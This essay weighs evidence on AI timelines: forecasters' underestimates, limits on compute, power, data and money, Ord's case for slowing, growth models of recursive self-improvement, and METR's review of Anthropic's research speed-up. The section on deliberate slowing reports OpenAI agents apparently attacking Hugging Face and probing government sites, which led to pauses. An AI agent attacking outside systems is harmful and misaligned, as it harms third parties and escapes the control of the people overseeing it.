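In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side of the bet an 85% chance, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A month later, traders on Manifold gave a computer only a 52% chance of passing by the end of 2029, in a market listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Metaculus's other forecasts at the time suggest that 85% was too high. Its median date for an AI to pass any long Turing test with informed, adversarial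 judges was May 2029, which implies not much more than an even chance by the end of that year. The bet also depends on someone organising the test in time.

Kurzweil's earlier predictions are a poor guide to whether he will win his bet, because people disagree about how many came true. In 2010 he counted 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct. Armstrong later had volunteers grade the same predictions, and they judged only about half correct. Volunteers also judged most of his predictions for 2019 wrong. Karnofsky looked widely for systematic evidence on other futurists and reports on his blog, Cold Takes, that his main finding was that their records are hard to judge.

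### The recent errors

Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

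In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the institute's forecasting panel in August 2025, so he could score his own predictions alongside those of other experts, superforecasters and the public. The table gives the main cases.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
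|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
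| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies. Todd estimates that the progress they expected within six months took six to 18 months. That is a small error on a six-month forecast, but if the same factor applied to a forecast of human-level AI in five years, it could take 15 years.

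The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution, and doing so could take years. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

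Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% can keep doubling, so early gains look small even when the rate of growth is high.

Three of his five formal forecasts did fall within the ranges he gave, and his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. His errors are also less independent than they appear in the list, because nearly all of them depended on whether the faster trend would continue. Anyone who guessed right about that would look skilled on five or six measures at once.

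*AI 2027* was one of the few forecasts to predict faster progress than occurred. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Weighting each prediction equally raises it to 75%, but almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI agents were accurate, including that they would impress people in demonstrations but bungle tasks in practice. The scenario overestimated the leading company's lead over its competitors, predicting three to nine months when the real lead was two months at most.

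The scenario described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to add another half-year to a year. Progress has since moved closer to the scenario's pace, and Todd puts it at 70–90% overall. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario projected. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

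These grades are good evidence of how fast AI is improving, and they justify giving more weight to what forecasters who expected rapid progress predict for the next year or two. But they can't validate a date for human-level AI. Someone who expected benchmark scores to rise quickly but thought human-level work would need a further discovery would have scored just as well as someone who expected human-level AI in 2028.

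Forecasts of AI's economic effects were much more accurate. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. GDP and employment are closer than a mathematics score to what most people mean by human-level AI, but they may also lag behind what AI can do, because companies may take years to reorganise around a system that can already do their work.

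## Whether computing power, money and data can keep growing

AI improved faster than most forecasters expected while companies were using several times more computation each year. Projections that extend this trend assume that the growth in computation continues or that something replaces it. Growth this fast has to slow eventually, and an early slowdown would push back most of the dates forecasters have given for human-level AI.

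### What training compute growth consists of

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. In a separate analysis starting in 2018, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2 times a year and split it into three factors:

- the number of chips, which grew 1.7 times a year
- the speed of each chip, which grew 1.4 times
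- the length of training runs, which grew 1.5 times

These multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model.

Cotra instead divided the growth into spending and the price of computation, and the two breakdowns roughly agree. Developers run more chips for longer, so chip-hours grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year, and chip-hours are most of what a developer pays for. Epoch AI found in its cost study that the cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Spending therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and faster chips account for the rest.

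The growth in run length will probably end first. A longer run does more computation, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. The effective compute of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses improvements of 3 times a year for methods and 1.35 for chips, which makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4. The best length is therefore about 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate. On the current trend, leading runs will reach that length around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

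If run length then stays constant, the other two factors give growth of 2.4 times a year, so a tenfold increase in training compute would take 2.6 years instead of 1.6. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but the computing power behind leading runs already grows about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. To grow faster, the largest runs would have to take a bigger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so taking all of it would give them at most five times as much.

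### The physical limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 took, would probably be feasible by 2030. The table gives the largest run each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
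|---|---|
| Electric power, one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power, many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

#### Power

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected the power needed for a given amount of computation to fall by a factor of four with more efficient chips, two with less precise arithmetic, and three with longer runs. Together these would reduce it by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

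American power stations produce 477 GW on average, so the country has plenty of electricity. Delivering 6 GW to one place is harder, because new transmission lines take about ten years and new power plants recently waited five years on average to connect to the grid. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Epoch AI estimated that building dedicated gas plants would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. A company could also draw on several grids by splitting a training run between data centres in different regions. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre, though it is unclear how far apart they were.

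#### Chips and memory

The same run would take almost 20 million H100s, or fewer of a faster chip. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. In 2024, factories had enough capacity to make the processors, and Nvidia's H100s took only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, which suppliers had nearly sold out until 2026, and in the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year.

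#### Data

The data limit follows from a rule of thumb. Training takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word), and developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. For a dataset of D tokens, the training compute is therefore

6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. Images and video might supply the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, though nobody knows how much they help a model reason.

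Developers can also have models generate training data. Epoch AI estimated that this might double the computation a training run needs, which is equal to only six months of growth if computation grows fourfold each year. Generated data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Training text may therefore run short soonest for the kinds of work where progress is already hardest to measure.

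#### Signal delay

The time signals take to travel between chips limits the size of a training run, because each update to the model must finish before the next begins. Epoch AI worked through an extreme case, with data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each update would take 110 milliseconds, so 300 days would allow about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 300 times the 2030 target. Delays inside a single cluster set a somewhat lower limit, but it is also well above the target.

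### What companies have built since

Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus held the equivalent of 760,000 in May 2026. Under the plans listed at that point, Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

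Those two plans imply a doubling about every ten months, slower than growth so far. Growth may be starting to slow, or companies may not yet have announced everything they will build. From 1.1 million in July 2026, the largest site would reach 20 million around the end of 2028 at the past rate, or in early 2030 at the planned rate. Either would be soon enough for the 2030 estimate, provided a company could devote the whole site to one run.

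Other evidence is mixed. The Stargate campus that the press linked to Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024 was to draw up to 5 GW by 2030. OpenAI now has Stargate projects at several sites. The Abilene site held about 510,000 H100 equivalents by May 2026, but Epoch AI's latest observations showed none at seven others. The world had just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The computing power added each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, slower than the growth of about six times that Epoch AI estimates for 2023.

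Training also competes with other uses for these chips. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and running finished models for customers each take about a third of AI's power. In May 2026 it found that demand for running models seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A company that can't meet its customers' demand has a strong reason to use new chips to serve them rather than for training.

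### How much more money there is

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Most of the increase is for AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding at that pace.

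Lenders and investors still seem willing to provide the money. According to a case study of Anthropic in the same collection, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Spending on one training run could rise about 2,500-fold before reaching 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, and world output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so 1% is roughly $1 trillion. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year from early 2025, it would reach that level in about nine years, in 2034. If chips also keep giving 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, a training run at that level would use about 37,000 times as much computation as GPT-4.5's. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy unless someone was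 willing to exceed 1%.

This is close to an upper limit. The $400 million covers only the part of the chips' working life that the run used, but a company has to buy the whole machine. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes Epoch AI's projection that the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion in June 2030 if trends continue. One more fivefold increase would bring its price to $1 trillion. The four companies' total capital spending for 2026 is already around 0.7% of world output.

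Investors may also stop well before the money runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will raise spending in steps, checking what each generation of AI earns before paying for the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so the waits between checks will grow. Investors will probably continue if AI earns enough, since the workers it might replace earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, as Patel pointed out.

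### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks progress will slow even if companies keep buying chips, because each further gain costs too much. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Pretraining still improved models steadily while developers could multiply compute cheaply. When adding more became too expensive, they turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer.

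Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the part of this second phase that needed relatively little computation is nearly over. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much computation per answer raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computation to raise the score from 20% to 80%. He estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning.

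Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with so little reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI's Grok 4 seemed to reach that point in July 2025, and Ord thought other companies were close. Letting models reason for longer would still improve results, but companies pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model.

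In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute him. He had also said that METR's task lengths might keep rising because companies were spending more on each attempt. He thought growth in compute would matter perhaps half as much to progress as it had since 2020. He allowed that a new way to use computation could take over as gains from the old ones flatten, as Kurzweil said happens with computing technologies, but saw no guarantee that it would arrive on time.

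Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that costs fall quickly once a model can do a task. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, another reached the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the price. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a system that first did a job for ten times a person's wage would match the wage within 12 to 17 months. The cost of reasoning would then cause a delay of a year or two rather than a lasting barrier, although Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

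Epoch AI also thinks Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and better training methods can more than double the gain from a given increase in compute. This considerably weakens the figure of 10,000, but not his simpler point that reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than total compute.

Another reply is that methods would keep improving. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* calculates that even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing, better methods would multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they would raise it tenfold every 1.6 years, as fast as physical compute alone has grown recently.

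This reply assumes that methods improve at the same rate when compute grows more slowly. Their progress may slow too, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which already use about a third of AI's power. If methods improved twofold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would take 2.2 years to grow tenfold. If they improved 1.5-fold, it would take 3.1 years. The size of this slowdown matters more to the forecast than Ord's exact figures for reinforcement learning, and is much less certain than the physical limits.

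### Deliberate slowing

Projections also assume that people will want to develop AI as fast as they can. Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt to stop, but in 2026 companies paused some of their work. OpenAI found in July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

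In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the industry to coordinate its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Some academics want firmer limits, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes caps on the resources AI may use.

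A pause of a few weeks hardly changes a forecast measured in years. A pause in training may also delay AI by less time than the pause lasts, because factories keep making chips and builders keep working on data centres. Limits on chips or data centres would have a more lasting effect, but the US government showed little sign of supporting them. President Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI. Still, the pauses show that competition doesn't always keep companies training at full speed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

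These forecasts differ in whether they allow for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 dates, including a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, apply only if no one deliberately slows development. Extensions of METR's trend in task length make the same assumption without stating it. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP describes what companies could do by 2030, whether or not they do it. Someone who wants an overall probability has to reduce these estimates to allow for pauses, regulation and a loss of investment. Metaculus forecasts should already allow for these, because forecasters there predict when something will happen under whatever conditions arise.

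### What a slowdown would do to the dates

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an increase like the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. If AI doesn't reach human level before the slowdown, the post says, it might take decades. That delay would make most current forecasts wrong, but much of the increase in compute would still happen by the early 2050s.

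A slowdown affects the lifetime claim by lowering the yearly chance of success. Suppose no one knows how much effective compute human-level AI needs, and each further order of magnitude is about equally likely to be enough. The yearly chance is then roughly proportional to the number of orders of magnitude developers cross each year. If physical compute grows 4.2 times a year and better methods multiply its effect by 3 each year, they cross 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. That falls to 0.62 if spending stops growing but methods keep improving at the same rate, and to 0.32 if progress in methods also slows to 1.5 times a year.

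The table starts with a 4% chance in each year from 2027, chosen only for illustration, and reduces it in those proportions from 2031.

| From 2031 | Yearly chance | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4% | 15% | 62% | 95% |
| Spending stops growing | 2.3% | 15% | 47% | 83% |
| Methods slow too | 1.2% | 15% | 33% | 64% |

The larger slowdown nearly halves the chance of human-level AI by 2050 but cuts the 2100 figure by only about a third, because slower progress still accumulates over seventy years. The slowdown would lower the chances more if human-level AI needed a discovery that extra computing power couldn't help researchers find. The yearly chance after 2030 would then depend mainly on how many people kept looking for that discovery, and a collapse in investment could reduce that number too.

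## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough for a singularity

A slowdown in computing power would matter much less if AI could take over the research that improves AI. Some forecasters expect this, with a singularity to follow, though human-level AI could arrive without one. Suppose a company builds a system that does research as well as a good human researcher, and runs a million copies of it. AI research would then have far more workers, but whether progress keeps getting faster would depend on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

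Human-level AI would change a great deal even if the pace of research stayed the same. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might come after human-level AI, estimates that better chips and methods cut the computing cost of a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The study calls the result "cognitive industrialization". It requires no AI more capable than today's, and it could transform many industries without making the future unforeseeable.

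### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Even if every machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable, which designs one that is 5% more capable, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements continue forever, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. An explosion requires that the gains don't shrink like this and that each generation doesn't take much longer than the last.

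The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more capable than its designers can build one 10% more capable than itself, capability grows by a factor of 1.1 with each generation and rises a thousandfold in about 73 generations. That would take about six years if each generation took a month, or 73 years if each took a year.

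Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines Chalmers's evidence for the thesis, which is mainly the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers noted that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet this was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

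These criticisms refute the thesis as a general law, but Chalmers's conclusion only requires proportionality to last until machines far surpass people. Whether it would last that long depends on how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it.

### A model of the feedback

Economists who study innovation use a simple growth model for this. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods and L the amount of research labour. In suitable units,

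growth rate of A = A^(−β) × L^λ

Here β measures how much harder further progress becomes as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. A λ below 1 means doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, for instance because some duplicate each other's work.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, better methods let the same chips run more copies, so L grows with A. Replacing L with A gives

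growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β. If they are equal, A grows exponentially, and if β is larger, growth slows. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect for three illustrative pairs of values.

| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, in multiples of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
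| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | the same | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 |

In the first case growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first doubling. Even then, growth can take years. If methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the first doubling takes between seven and eight months. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then take 4.7 years in the first case, 6.3 in the second and 12.7 in the third. A much more sudden explosion requires λ well above β, or a large jump in research labour at the start.

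Some advocates have proposed much steeper curves. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. No physical quantity can actually become infinite. World population had been growing hyperbolically when a 1960 model implied it would be infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect limits to turn any such curve into an S-curve, but say nobody knows when that would happen to AI research. AI could still far exceed human ability before its progress levels off.

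### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and slow experiments

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. Easy discoveries, like the fish near the surface, go first, and each later one takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems.

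In the growth model, harder problems mean a positive β, which slows growth but doesn't rule out acceleration. Thorstad's main example from computing even gives some support to his opponents. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, while each unit of research became 18 times less productive. The industry therefore needed 18 times as much research to sustain the same growth rate. Over those 43 years transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times and research effort about 4.2 times. For the growth rate to stay constant, A^β and L^λ must rise together, so

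λ ÷ β = 21.5 ÷ 4.2, or about 5.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.12, the first ten doublings together would take only 3.4 times as long as the first one. So growth can explode even if ideas get much harder to find, provided research labour grows in proportion to the technology. Growth in chip making has not exploded because people do most of the research that improves chips, and factories take years to build.

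For AI methods, the same calculation can give a result above or below the threshold, depending on how fast research effort has grown. Threefold improvement a year is about 1.6 doublings. If effort has doubled every year, λ ÷ β is 1.6 and AI systems doing the research would accelerate progress, but if effort has doubled every six months, the ratio is 0.8 and progress would slow. It is also unclear what to count as effort, because AI research relies on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' labour, and the two have grown at different rates.

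That computing power is the model's most serious omission. Suppose research output depends four fifths on labour and one fifth on computing power for experiments, C:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × (L^0.8 × C^0.2)^λ

If C stays fixed and λ is 0.6, the exponent on labour falls to 0.48. With β at 0.5, the explosion in the first row of the table no longer occurs, and each doubling takes slightly longer than the last. Defenders reply that a better researcher learns more from each experiment and that companies would keep buying chips, both of which would make an explosion more likely. Still, a modest dependence on experiments is enough to change the result when λ and β are close.

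Thorstad makes the point about bottlenecks more generally. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The formula, for a share s that stays at its old speed while the rest goes k times faster, is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

This is a good argument against a thousandfold acceleration in AI research, but a weaker one against smaller accelerations, and even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. Researchers can also try to ease the bottleneck, for example by finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones.

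Thorstad's remaining empirical argument is that capability grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance.

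How fast board-game programs appear to improve depends on the scale used. Chess Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points, and a player rated 800 above should score about 100 times as many. A rating that rises in a straight line therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning. But the feedback depends on how much research a better system can do, which no game rating measures. If research labour grows only as A^φ, with φ below 1, the condition for acceleration becomes λφ > β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, φ has to exceed 0.83, so Thorstad's objection could be decisive even if capability grows only a little more slowly than A.

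Kevin Kelly, whose "Maes–Garreau law" concerned forecasters' hopes of escaping death, also doubts that intelligence is enough for rapid scientific progress. In *Thinkism*, he accepts that a smarter-than-human AI could well appear by 2045, but not that it would then solve science's remaining problems in days by thinking about them. No one can learn how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the data needed to choose between hypotheses don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments and wait for the cells to grow and age. Similarly, physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, however intelligent they were.

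Kelly is right about medicine and particle physics, and his argument is a good reason to expect a delay between an explosion in AI research and a transformation of everything else. It applies mostly to the last of the steps Nielsen separated. It applies less to AI research, because AI experiments run on computers, though the largest training runs still take months. A commenter on Kelly's essay adds that scientists increasingly experiment on simulations of the physical world. Kelly answers that they must test those simulations against the physical world, and that these tests can go only as fast as the world allows.

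### Anthropic's figures and the outside checks

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how much AI speeds up its own research. It has set a threshold at which AI accelerates research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, by the time it reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Its later estimates were higher. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5.

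METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR said in May that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff and offer them finer answer options.

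METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from inside to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists the resulting assessment as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk, dated 5 November.

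The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. After weighing all its evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

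METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these explained why it lasted. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from the old rate to twice that rate, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

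Infobae says staff told METR that AI still serves mainly as an assistant to the people doing the research, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. By the bottleneck formula, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast.

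The finding has serious weaknesses. The index measures tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Ramez Naam's estimates of how reliably agents do real research tasks at Google and OpenAI also suggest this. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team disagreed about parts of the assessment. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

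Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely but conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

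METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its judgement that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the new findings to show that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. The estimate is better evidence than a company's figures alone, but a second team with the same access might interpret the unpublished data differently.

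Even if the estimate is right, it can't show whether an explosion has begun, because in the growth model adding AI labour raises the growth rate immediately, whatever the values of λ and β. With λ at 0.6, doubling the growth rate takes about 3.2 times as much research labour. Progress then keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β, as better AI does more research, but if β is larger, the faster growth fades unless companies add labour or computing power from outside the loop. Researchers would have to track the speed-up through several more generations of models to tell which is happening.

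METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time. It saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion. Its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Many forecasters nevertheless took the report as strong evidence. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration like that seen in 2026 at about 4%. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

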